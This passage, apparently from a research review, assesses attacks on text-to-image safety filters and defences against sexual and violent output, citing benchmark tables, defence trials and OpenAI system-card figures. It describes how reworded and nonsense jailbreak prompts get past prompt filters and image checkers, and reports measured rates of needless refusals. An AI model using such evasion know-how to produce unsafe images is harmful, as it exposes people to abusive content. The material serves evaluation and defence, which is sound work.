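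| Adversarial | 2,000 | One published attack, in two versions |

People checked the 8,797 candidate prompts by hand, rejected 36.8 per cent as safe or irrelevant, and sorted the harmful ones into nine categories, including sexual content, hate, disinformation and copyright. They rejected 371 of the 500 candidates from 4chan, which suggests that abusive text often makes a poor prompt for an abusive picture.

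Jin and colleagues used two versions of the adversarial prompts, one with nonsense words and one with all words not found in a dictionary removed. The table includes most of the prompt filters. The first column covers all harmful and adversarial prompts together, and the second covers all harmless prompts. The other columns show the share of each kind of prompt that each filter caught.

| Prompt filter | All harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Sexual | Illegal activity | Adversarial, with nonsense | Adversarial, nonsense removed |
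|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 8.1% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 86.9% | 64.7% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% | 75.6% | 23.2% | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| Azure | 32.4% | 0.2% | 45.9% | 5.0% | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| Google | 75.9% | 9.6% | 71.4% | 93.2% | 83.5% | 76.8% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 0.1% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 70.7% | 69.5% |
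| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 89.8% | 88.4% | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 84.3% | 74.3% | 97.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 87.5% |

Eight of the eleven filters with usable results caught a larger share of the nonsense adversarial prompts than of any category of ordinary harmful prompt. The DistilBERT classifier, a small language model trained to recognise NSFW text, caught 98.2 per cent of the nonsense prompts but only 23.2 per cent of plain requests about illegal activity, so it missed a far larger share of prompts when the subject was unfamiliar than when the wording was.

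However, the attack had tuned its prompts to Stable Diffusion, not to these filters. The result shows that the prompts transfer badly, which helps a service whose filter is secret, but it doesn't show how well the same filters would block prompts from someone who could test them on the filters first.

Removing the nonsense words made the prompts somewhat harder to catch for every filter except the word list. The share that GPT-4o-mini caught fell from 98.5 to 87.9 per cent. This fits the idea that the nonsense itself helps filters detect a prompt, but the fall is small, so most of these prompts evidently contain other signs of their subject.

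### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Jin and colleagues conclude that filters based on large language models perform best overall. GPT-4o-mini with a few examples in its instructions had the highest accuracy, 87.2 per cent. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because 10,000 of the 15,750 prompts are harmless, so a filter that blocked nothing would score 63.5 per cent. GPT-4o caught the most harmful prompts but scored 61.8 per cent because it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones.

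Llama Guard 3, a model built for moderation, flagged no prompts. That should have given it an accuracy of 63.5 per cent, but the reported figure is 68.1 per cent. Something probably went wrong in the test, so it is weak evidence about the model.

The balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 prompts on a service are harmful, and the filters perform as they did in the benchmark.

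| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77 | 23 | 661 |
| OpenAI | 44 | 56 | 14 |

With GPT-4o-mini, about nine out of ten blocked prompts would be harmless. With OpenAI's moderation tool, only about a quarter would be harmless, but more than half of the harmful prompts would get through. A company with many ordinary customers may well prefer the moderation tool, so a low catch rate can be deliberate.

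OpenAI's tool had the highest area under the ROC curve (AUROC), 0.933. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so the tool ranked the prompts very well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the harmful ones. Its low catch rate also comes partly from the benchmark's definition of harm. The tool caught 69.7 per cent of the sexual prompts but only 5.1 per cent of those about copyright, which a general moderation tool may not be meant to block.

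### The image checkers

For the image test, Jin and colleagues used 6,000 harmless and 5,439 unsafe pictures from ten generators, all labelled by people.

| Image checker | Unsafe pictures caught | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
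| Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Most of these checkers missed nearly half or more of the unsafe pictures, even though nobody had altered the pictures to deceive them. Q16 and both versions of Multihead Detector rely on CLIP features. GPT-4o, a general model that processes both text and images, did much better without a higher rate of false alarms. This may be because it can use context, which matters for categories such as harassment and disinformation, where no single object makes a picture harmful.

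OpenAI's moderation tool failed differently here than on text. Its AUROC was 0.504, about what random scores would give, so a lower threshold would not have helped. Speed is another constraint, since LlavaGuard, which also combines language and vision, took 12.6 seconds per picture, while the CLIP-based checkers took about 0.2 seconds or less.

False-alarm rates may be higher in everyday use than in this test. Jin and colleagues chose the harmless prompts by a harmfulness score and then had people check the pictures, which probably excluded many borderline cases such as medical drawings and nudes in classical paintings. They list Stable Diffusion's own checker among those they evaluated, but it is missing from the main comparison, which therefore gives no figure for the weakness of its fixed concept list.

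### From passing a filter to an unsafe picture

In the last test, Jin and colleagues ran five attacks on 400 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and Multihead Detector as the image checker. GPT-4o then judged whether the images that passed both were harmful, and people verified its verdicts. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Kind of attack | Passed both checkers | Judged harmful | Confirmed by people |
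|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewording, attack A | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| Fluent rewording, attack B | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| Replacement of individual words | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| Nonsense string, attack C | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Nonsense string, attack D | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% |

Of the 400 prompts in attack B, 207 (51.75 per cent) passed both checkers, but only 22 (5.50 per cent) also gave a picture people considered harmful. A paper could report either percentage as the success rate. The other 185 that passed mostly show that rewording a request until it looks harmless tends to make it harmless. The two rates are nearly the same for the nonsense strings, because few prompts passed and those that did kept their harmful meaning.

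The fluent attacks get past a language-model filter far more often than nonsense does, but they produce only slightly more harmful pictures. Attack A produced 32 confirmed cases, and replacing individual words produced 27.

The results have no row for the 400 original prompts, and without that baseline the table can't show how much any of the five attacks adds. In the earlier test, GPT-4o-mini missed an average of 17 per cent of the ordinary harmful prompts in the eight categories used here. At that rate, about 67 of the 400 would pass the filter unaltered. Multihead Detector missed 46 per cent of unsafe pictures, so up to 31 of the 67 might get through with a harmful picture. That would be a success rate of almost 8 per cent with no attack, close to the best result in the table. The true baseline is probably lower, since the prompts that a filter misses tend to be milder.

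Jin and colleagues also conclude that older generators tend to be more vulnerable, because more prompts passed the checkers with them, but their results hardly support this. For attack A, the share of prompts that passed ranged from 54.00 to 58.50 per cent across seven generators, and it was highest for HunyuanDiT, one of the newer ones. The share judged harmful ranged from 4.75 to 8.25 per cent, and with 400 prompts the larger figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A prompt filter works the same way whichever generator follows it, so the share that passes mainly measures the filter.

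### The judge and the number of tries

An attack on a system with an image checker counts as a success when the checker classifies a picture as safe and the judge classifies it as harmful. The success rate therefore partly measures how often the two classifiers disagree. No attack could succeed if a study used the same classifier for both jobs, while a weak checker paired with a strict judge would make even mediocre attacks look dangerous.

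In the benchmark, the human-confirmed rate is never higher than the automatic rate for any attack or generator, which suggests that the annotators reviewed only the pictures that GPT-4o, the automatic judge, had flagged. If so, their review could remove false alarms but could not find harmful pictures that GPT-4o had passed. When used as an image checker, GPT-4o missed 13.6 per cent of unsafe pictures.

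Jin and colleagues' formal definition of success requires a picture to be harmful and to match the original request, but their description of the success rate mentions only harm. A picture that is violent in a way the attacker did not ask for would meet only the second, looser standard. That standard makes more sense for an operator, because an unsafe picture is a problem whether or not it matches the request.

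Judges can disagree far more than these figures suggest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, found that one type of attack succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7 per cent when another model scored the content of the answers.

The success rate also depends on the number of pictures generated per prompt. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to 74.47 per cent for plain-language prompts. That top figure comes from an early Stable Diffusion model under one checker, and it counts a prompt as successful if any of four pictures succeeds. With a single picture, the rate was 54.95 per cent. If every prompt had the same chance of success, four independent tries would have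 given about 96 per cent, so these prompts, too, must differ a great deal in how often they succeed. The four-picture rate is the relevant one for a service that returns four pictures per request, while the single-picture rate is the better guide to how many unsafe images the attack would produce in total.

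## Controlled trials of defences against sexual and violent output

Researchers usually test a new defence in a controlled trial, giving the same generator the same attack prompts with and without the defence and comparing how many unsafe pictures it produces. Readers judging such a trial need to know whether anyone adapted the attacks to the defence, who or what decided which pictures were unsafe, and how often the defence refused harmless prompts or spoiled the resulting pictures.

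### Filters that read the embedding

A prompt filter can check the prompt's embedding instead of its words. The generator works from the embedding, so if a misspelt word makes it draw a forbidden subject, the embedding should contain some information about that subject. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which works like Stable Diffusion's image checker but compares the prompt's embedding with those of a list of forbidden prompts. With a threshold of 0.80, the filter blocks a prompt with a similarity score of 0.81 and passes one with a score of 0.79, although the generator might draw much the same picture from both.

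Latent Guard and GuardT2I are more elaborate filters of this type. Latent Guard looks for harmful content in a latent space based on the generator's text embeddings, and GuardT2I uses a language model to interpret the embedding. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares both with its own detector, In-Generation Detection (IGD), which works while the image is forming. The comparison used 647 prompts from I2P, the test set of users' prompts, and a second set made by applying five families of attack to sexual I2P prompts. Each set also included as many harmless captions from the MS-COCO photo collection as it had harmful prompts. The "captions blocked" columns show how many of these captions a filter would block with its threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the harmful prompts.

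| Filter | I2P: accuracy | I2P: AUROC | I2P: captions blocked | Attacks: accuracy | Attacks: AUROC | Attacks: captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 57.3% | 0.669 | 85.6% | 61.3% | 0.705 | 79.2% |
| GuardT2I | 51.7% | 0.872 | 56.9% | 65.2% | 0.969 | 15.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 57.5% | 0.889 | 44.5% | 66.1% | 0.932 | 34.7% |
| IGD | 91.0% | 0.955 | 26.1% | 93.9% | 0.981 | 7.4% |

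GuardT2I's accuracy on I2P is close to chance, but its AUROC shows that it usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its threshold suited this test badly, so the accuracy columns are a poor measure of how good the filters could be.

The I2P columns have another problem. JailbreakDiffBench labels more than a third of I2P's prompts as safe or irrelevant to safety, so a filter that has to catch 95 per cent of I2P must flag many harmless prompts. The attack columns are somewhat better evidence, and GuardT2I clearly beats Latent Guard in them, though these are still a competitor's measurements of both filters.

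### Rewriting the prompt after an unsafe picture

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that changes the prompt and needs only black-box access to the generator. After the first picture is generated, NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, checks it. If NudeNet flags the picture, DiSCO adds twelve tokens to the prompt and generates another picture. Pictures that are not flagged are left unchanged.

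To choose the tokens, DiSCO compares candidate pictures with 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures that the same generator made and people labelled. A candidate picture $y$ gets the score

$$J = \frac{1-\lambda}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\cos\bigl(\phi(y),\phi(y_i^{+})\bigr)-\frac{\lambda}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\cos\bigl(\phi(y),\phi(y_j^{-})\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_j^{-}$ are safe and unsafe reference pictures, $R$ is 8 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose one candidate has an average similarity of 0.70 to the safe pictures and 0.60 to the unsafe ones, which gives a score of 0.05. Another has 0.65 and 0.45, which gives 0.10. It wins, although it looks less like the safe pictures, because it is further from the unsafe ones.

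In DiSCO, a language model proposes four next tokens for each of the four best prompts so far. Choosing twelve tokens this way requires generating 180 candidate pictures. Each picture takes only four denoising steps, but the total is 720 steps, about as many as for 14 ordinary pictures at 50 steps each.

The table gives the share of attack prompts that led to nudity, averaged over four attack families, and the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) on 100 harmless captions. In the last four rows, Stable Diffusion 1.4 already has another defence. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) and SAFREE steer the model away from unsafe concepts during image generation, while RECE and ESD change its weights.

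| System | Unsafe, without DiSCO | Unsafe, with DiSCO | CLIP score, without | CLIP score, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% | 26.4 | 25.4 |
| Flux | 40.7% | 22.1% | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.4 with SLD, strongest setting | 40.7% | 23.0% | 24.5 | 22.7 |
| 1.4 with SAFREE | 28.3% | 12.6% | 25.7 | 24.2 |
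| 1.4 with RECE | 12.7% | 4.0% | 25.7 | 24.9 |
| 1.4 with ESD | 11.7% | 4.8% | 25.7 | 24.1 |

NudeNet both triggers DiSCO and scores the result. A service that runs NudeNet could withhold every flagged picture, and its rate of unsafe pictures by this measure would be zero. DiSCO's benefit is that it can provide an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. It did so for about three in ten flagged prompts on plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, and for about six in ten with ESD in place.

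Much of the gain comes from adding any text to the prompt and drawing again. In a separate test on 340 flagged prompts, 73.2 per cent still gave an unsafe picture after the team added a random suffix, compared with 63.1 per cent after the full search, so the random suffix accounts for 27 of the 37 percentage points gained. The team didn't report a test of redrawing the original prompt with a new seed, which might have done nearly as well as the random suffix. Scoring candidates only by similarity to the safe pictures was no better than random (73.0 per cent), so most of the search's advantage over a random suffix comes from the unsafe references.

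The team measured CLIP scores with DiSCO applied to every harmless caption, which lowered the scores by 0.8 to 1.8 points. They weighed a 4.7 per cent loss of fidelity on the undefended models against a 37.3 per cent gain in safety, but the two percentages aren't comparable, because even a badly wrong picture has a CLIP score well above zero. In normal use, DiSCO would add a suffix to a harmless prompt only if NudeNet raised a false alarm. The suffix can then add subjects that are common in the training data, such as the Minions cartoon characters.

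### Removing the concept from the weights

Concept removal tries to take away the generator's ability to draw a forbidden subject, which filters and prompt rewriting leave intact. ESD retrains the denoiser to suppress the concept, and RECE edits the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. DiSCO's trial also includes results for ESD and RECE without DiSCO, using the same prompts and judge.

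| Attack family | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With ESD | With RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 89.5% | 23.2% | 3.2% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 67.9% | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 76.7% | 6.2% | 32.0% |
| P4D | 34.1% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

RECE and ESD both cut the average from 67 per cent to about 12, but RECE did better against Ring-A-Bell and ESD against MMA-Diffusion. A trial that used only one of these attacks would have ranked one method far ahead of the other.

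A model can still draw a concept it was retrained to remove, because the retraining covers only some of the ways to ask for it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that a retrained model may no longer draw a scene from the exact words used in its retraining but still draw it from an unusual description. Prompt filters fail on out-of-distribution prompts for much the same reason.

Developers also cannot remove a concept by deleting one part of the network, because concepts share features. The model uses the same features to draw bare skin, faces and hands, so removing them would spoil ordinary portraits. Retraining gently enough to spare portraits leaves most of those features in place. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite a model that was trained to forget churches and stopped drawing steeples but still drew the rest of the building.

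Adversarial training is the usual answer to the gap in wording. Instead of removing the concept for a fixed list of prompts, developers search during training for prompts that still produce it, and train on those. In its general form, adversarial unlearning solves

$$\min_\theta\;\Bigl[\max_{x'}\,L_{\text{remove}}(\theta,x')+\beta\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\Bigr]$$

The first loss is large if the model with weights $\theta$ still draws the concept from prompt $x'$. The second is large if its pictures from harmless prompts have changed, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two losses. LEAF uses the same pattern to make a text encoder resist typos, and AdvUnlearn uses it to remove concepts. The protection covers only the kinds of prompt that the inner search can find, and a larger $\beta$ preserves more harmless pictures but weakens removal. Neither DiSCO's trial nor the one in *Disciplined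 Diffusion* includes AdvUnlearn, so neither measures how much the adversarial search adds.

### Scoring the prompt and blurring the picture

Disciplined Diffusion (DDiffusion) keeps the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adds a safety stage at each end. A small network first converts the prompt's CLIP embedding into a form that separates harmful from harmless prompts more cleanly. The method then finds the prompt's 11 nearest neighbours among stored harmful prompts and its nearest neighbours among harmless ones. A second network turns the two distances into a safety score. An attacker would have to make a prompt resemble a whole group of harmless prompts, which should be harder than staying just below the threshold for a single forbidden prompt.

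If the score marks the prompt as unsafe, the generator still draws a provisional picture, which the user doesn't see. DDiffusion disturbs one patch of its latent at a time and computes

$$\Delta_{ij}=\max\bigl\{0,\;S(y,r)-S(\hat y_{ij},r)\bigr\}$$

Here $S$ is CLIP similarity, $y$ is the provisional picture, $\hat y_{ij}$ is the picture with patch $(i,j)$ disturbed, and $r$ is a weighted average of the harmful neighbours. If the similarity is 0.30 and disturbing one patch lowers it to 0.22, that patch scores 0.08 and probably shows something harmful. A patch that leaves the similarity at 0.30 when disturbed scores 0. DDiffusion blurs the high-scoring patches and returns the picture, so an attacker can't easily tell that it was filtered.

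In the trial, NudeNet counted exposed body parts. The table shows the percentage reduction in that count compared with undefended Stable Diffusion on two prompt sets, and the CLIP score on captions of 25,000 harmless MS-COCO pictures. Safe-CLIP replaces the text encoder with a retrained one, and SafeGen alters the denoiser's self-attention layers.

| Defence | Fewer body parts, SneakyPrompt | Fewer body parts, I2P | CLIP score, harmless captions |
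|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 24.56 |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | 71.2% | 74.7% | – |
| Safe-CLIP | 44.5% | 34.3% | 24.21 |
| ESD | 84.2% | 63.9% | 23.97 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 81.8% | 82.6% | 23.03 |
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 92.7% | 24.33 |
| DDiffusion | 99.5% | 96.7% | 24.45 |

DDiffusion's own row is hard to trust. The paper reports a 99.5 per cent reduction on SneakyPrompt here, but 92.8 per cent for the same full method on the same prompt set in its test of components. In the paper's own tests, Stable Diffusion's image checker, at its default threshold, still classed the pictures from 14 to 20 per cent of the attack prompts as harmful. Some of those may be false alarms, and a share of prompts can't be compared directly with a count of body parts, but a reader who saw only the 99.5 per cent figure would expect far fewer harmful pictures.

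The sample pictures show clothed figures in new compositions, and the paper stresses that they are not blurred. A Gaussian blur cannot add clothes to a figure, so either the examples or the description of the method must be wrong.

The evidence on harmless prompts is weaker than the table suggests. The CLIP score barely changes, which is encouraging, but the threshold test gives the share of prompts DDiffusion flags only for the four harmful sets (94 to 99 per cent at the default setting). Without the same figure for harmless captions, readers cannot tell how selective the scorer is. The paper also cites LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, as evidence that harmless pictures stay close to the originals. But it gives undefended Stable Diffusion a score of 0.78. A picture compared with itself would score 0, so the team must have used some other pictures as the reference.

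### Detection from the predicted noise

Yang and colleagues' IGD uses the denoiser's noise estimate, which exists only while the generator is running. A small five-layer network classifies the estimate from step 5 of 50 as safe or unsafe. If the result is unsafe, the service can skip the remaining 45 steps.

A detector can work early, when the picture is still mostly noise. Zhang, Wang and Liu could often recognise the final object in attention maps from the first denoising step. On the I2P set, detection accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent at step 5 to 80.8 at step 15, then rose to 90.3 at step 50.

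The team trained the network on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 MS-COCO captions, and no attack prompts. They argue that attacks disguise the text but not the predicted noise. In a two-dimensional plot, the embeddings of Ring-A-Bell prompts lie apart from those of ordinary sexual prompts, while the predicted noise of the two groups overlaps.

Their own results weaken this argument. GuardT2I, which works from embeddings, had an accuracy of 99.6 per cent on Ring-A-Bell, against 94.8 per cent for IGD. An attack prompt can lie far from ordinary sexual prompts and still be easy to tell from harmless ones.

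IGD also had an advantage over its rivals, because its training and test prompts came from the same two sources. I2P prompts are users' requests to image generators, and MS-COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs, so a network could separate them quite well by recognising the style of picture, without detecting harm. IGD probably did this to some extent. Its accuracy of 91.0 per cent on 647 I2P prompts and 647 captions means about 117 errors, so it must have flagged at least 530 of the I2P prompts, or 82 per cent. JailbreakDiffBench's annotators would have called many of those harmless, and Yang and colleagues labelled the prompts by source, without judging any pictures. A test on harmless prompts from users of image generators would show whether IGD detects more than style.

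### Repair during generation

GuardPaint, which Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, tested on five generators, repairs part of the picture before the generator has finished it. In the recommended setting, it decodes the latent into a picture at each of the last two denoising steps. An image classifier, the auditor, looks for nudity and violence and marks where they appear. If it finds either, a second model redraws the marked region in five different ways, and the auditor scores each version. A repair $i$ has the value

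$$u_i=\max(0,\;S_i-S_0-0.01)\cdot \mathbf{1}[P_i\ge\tau_P]\cdot \mathbf{1}[F_i\ge\tau_F]\cdot B_i$$

$S_i$ and $S_0$ are the safety scores with and without the repair. $P_i$ measures visual quality and $F_i$ measures how well the image matches the prompt. Their minimums are $\tau_P$ and $\tau_F$. $B_i$ is the auditor's confidence that the harmful content is gone. The following example uses invented numbers, with $S_0 = 0.30$.

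| Repair | Safety score | Quality | Match with the prompt | Confidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Passes | Fails | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | Passes | Passes | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.60 | Passes | Passes | 0.9 | 0.26 |

GuardPaint would choose repair B and put it back into the latent, because repair A, though the safest, strays too far from the prompt. If every value is zero, the unsafe picture stays unchanged, so a service would still need an image checker at the end.

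An early version of the model that redraws the region learned to fill it with uniform blue, which satisfied the training objective but ruined the picture. Later versions smeared hands and feet. Dhoot and colleagues then added a penalty that is zero until the model's departure from the original model passes a threshold, then grows with the square of the excess. This discouraged smearing, and the model learned to draw clothes.

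In the published examples, the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 8.25 to 1.94 per cent for DACA and from 7.00 to 1.79 per cent for SneakyPrompt. The effect was smaller on newer models. On FLUX.1-dev, SneakyPrompt's rate fell from 8.25 to 6.99 per cent. The paper wrongly describes a fall from 5.25 to 3.92 per cent for MMA-Diffusion on SDXL as a reduction to near zero.

The starting rates are a serious weakness, because the team copied them from JailbreakDiffBench instead of measuring them. The team describes them as the undefended model's rates, but 8.25 and 7.00 per cent match Jin and colleagues' results for a system with a prompt filter and an image checker. An undefended model would probably have much higher rates. The two studies also seem to have used different numbers of prompts. Jin and colleagues used 400, so each of their rates is a multiple of 0.25 per cent, but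 none of the quoted GuardPaint rates is. The before-and-after figures therefore do not come from a strictly controlled trial, and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

On held-out pictures, the auditor caught 78 per cent of those with nudity and 89 per cent of those with violence, and it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the safe ones. Real performance is likely to be worse, because a vision-language model supplied the labels and the team left out borderline cases. Average scores for how well pictures matched their prompts stayed within 0.05 of the baseline, but an average can hide a few badly spoiled pictures. In one published example, GuardPaint altered the picture for a prompt requesting an oil painting of a classical marble nude in a gallery, although the team's own labelling rules class nudity in classical art as safe.

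Repair is also slow. In a test with ten attack prompts, each picture took 28 to 35 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about two minutes or more on FLUX.1-dev. Harmless pictures that the auditor passes need only a quick check.

### Which results can be compared

| Trial | Attacks | Measured cost to harmless prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Five families, none aimed at IGD | 7 to 26% of captions blocked when catching 95% of harmful prompts | None; the prompt's source sets the label |
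| DiSCO | Prompts released with four earlier attacks | CLIP score 0.8 to 1.8 points lower if applied to every prompt | NudeNet |
| DDiffusion | Existing prompt sets | CLIP score 0.1 points lower | NudeNet; Stable Diffusion's checker in one test |
| GuardPaint | Five families from a benchmark, none aimed at the auditor | Prompt-match scores within 0.05 | The benchmark's procedure |

None of these main results comes from attacks adapted to the new defence, so they are closer to upper limits on its strength than to estimates of it. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that attacks aimed at their auditor remain an open threat. The results for ESD and RECE in DiSCO's trial have the same limitation, because the team reused released prompts instead of running new searches against each altered model.

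Comparisons within one trial are the most reliable, since the prompts, generator and judge stay the same. Rates from different trials can differ widely even for the same defence. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues tested ESD with NudeNet as the judge, as did Yang and colleagues.

| Attack family | ESD's unsafe rate in the DiSCO trial | ESD's unsafe rate in the IGD trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 23.2% | 71.3% |
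| MMA-Diffusion | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| P4D | 2.7% | 55.0% |

The judge's settings are a likelier reason for gaps this large than the differences between prompts. In the IGD trial, ESD's nudity rate was 100 per cent for prompts about hate and 76 per cent for sexual prompts. Hateful prompts should not produce more nudity than sexual ones, so NudeNet was probably counting something else, such as faces or covered body parts. IGD's own rate in that comparison, 3.9 per cent on attack prompts, is the share of prompts it failed to detect and was not measured from images. Its apparent lead over concept removal is therefore very weak evidence that it works better.

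The trials agree more closely on how much the defences degrade images from harmless prompts. ESD lowered the CLIP score by 0.8 points in DiSCO's trial and 0.6 in DDiffusion's, while the strongest setting of SLD lowered it by 2.0 and 1.5. This setting of SLD therefore probably damages ordinary pictures more than ESD does. It is unclear which of the two protects better, because ESD did much better in DiSCO's trial but worse on I2P in DDiffusion's.

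These side effects occurred with MS-COCO captions, which mostly describe everyday scenes that any defence should handle easily. Prompts about swimwear, medicine or classical art would be a harder test and probably produce more false alarms.

There is also much less evidence about violence than about nudity. The main attack results for DiSCO and DDiffusion cover only nudity, and Yang and colleagues used only sexual prompts for their attacks. IGD's figures for violence come from unaltered I2P prompts, and catching 95 per cent of those would mean blocking 27 per cent of harmless captions. GuardPaint covers both subjects, but its main results combine them.

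## Evidence from deployed image services

Most of the trials of defences used open models that researchers could run themselves. Commercial services surround the generator with filters and often a chat model, and outsiders cannot inspect these additions. Outsiders know about such services mainly from the developers' own published tests and from cases in which harmful images reached the public.

### DALL-E 3 and ordinary words

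OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) describes work done before the model's release, including red teaming, in which people try to make a system break its rules. Early versions were vulnerable to what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words for things that look like the forbidden subject. Prompt filters have trouble catching these words because they are common and usually innocent. OpenAI concluded that the service needed several layers of protection, and it used filters on prompts and images, lists of blocked terms, refusals by ChatGPT and changes to the training data.

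Before sending users' prompts to DALL-E 3, ChatGPT also rewrote them, which The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes as a hidden form of moderation. Rewriting probably disrupts many optimised strings, since a suffix that depends on its exact characters may stop working when they change.

OpenAI's system card includes rare data from actual use. In more than 100,000 requests from an early trial, OpenAI found about 3,500 pictures of public figures, or just under 2.6 per cent. Some showed people the user had not named. A list of banned names cannot prevent that, so OpenAI lengthened the list and added a classifier that checks the finished picture.

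### GPT-4o: unsafe pictures and needless refusals

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) measures both kinds of error. GPT-4o's image generator is autoregressive (it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text), so the results are evidence about safeguards and not about diffusion models.

The chat model can refuse a request before it calls the image tool. If it makes the call, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules then check the generated image.

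OpenAI tested these layers with three sets of prompts. The first contained thousands of conversations from outside red teamers, who were free to develop jailbreaks. The second contained synthetic conversations about each part of the content rules, and the third contained text prompts meant to reflect real use. The filters were active in every test, and the table shows what the chat model's refusals added.

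| Prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Harmless requests refused, filters only | Harmless requests refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red team's prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points but raised needless refusals by 8.5 points. On realistic prompts, fewer than one harmless request in 100 was refused. Harmless requests in an adversarial test tend to be borderline cases, so the 14.4 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary customers.

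The realistic prompts also had the highest rate of unsafe output. Ordinary wording may get past the filters more easily than deliberate attacks do, but the sets may also differ in subject and severity. OpenAI does not give the number of harmful prompts in each set, so the 6.8 per cent figure cannot serve as an estimate of how often real users receive unsafe pictures.

The system handled violent, abusive or hateful imagery less accurately than erotic content. With every layer active, 4.8 per cent of the results from the red team's prompts were unsafe in the first category, against 2.1 per cent in the second. The system also refused 20.5 per cent of harmless requests in the violent, abusive or hateful category and 11.6 per cent in the erotic one. OpenAI allows violence in artistic and fictional settings, so a filter has to judge the context as well as the subject.

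These figures are not always simple shares of prompts. OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.999 on 25 examples involving instructions for illicit activities, but a simple share of 25 examples would be a multiple of 0.04. An automatic grader scored the output, and OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs or scores on a scale.

OpenAI replayed fixed conversations, so the test also cannot show what a red teamer would have tried next after the final filters blocked a request. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists who is on the team and what access they have among the main design choices. Testers with only black-box access cannot run gradient searches.

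OpenAI's rules also changed. The company had tried to stop DALL-E from drawing any public figure, but it allowed GPT-4o to draw adult public figures unless they opted out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes a move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. A picture that counted as a failure in 2023 could therefore count as a correct response in 2025, which makes error rates from the two years hard to compare.

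### What each layer caught in 2026

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 evaluates the prompt check and the image check separately. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, used an automatic grader to judge each image ten times, and measured how many of the rule-breaking images each check would have caught. In thinking mode, the model reasons about the request before it generates an image.

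| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

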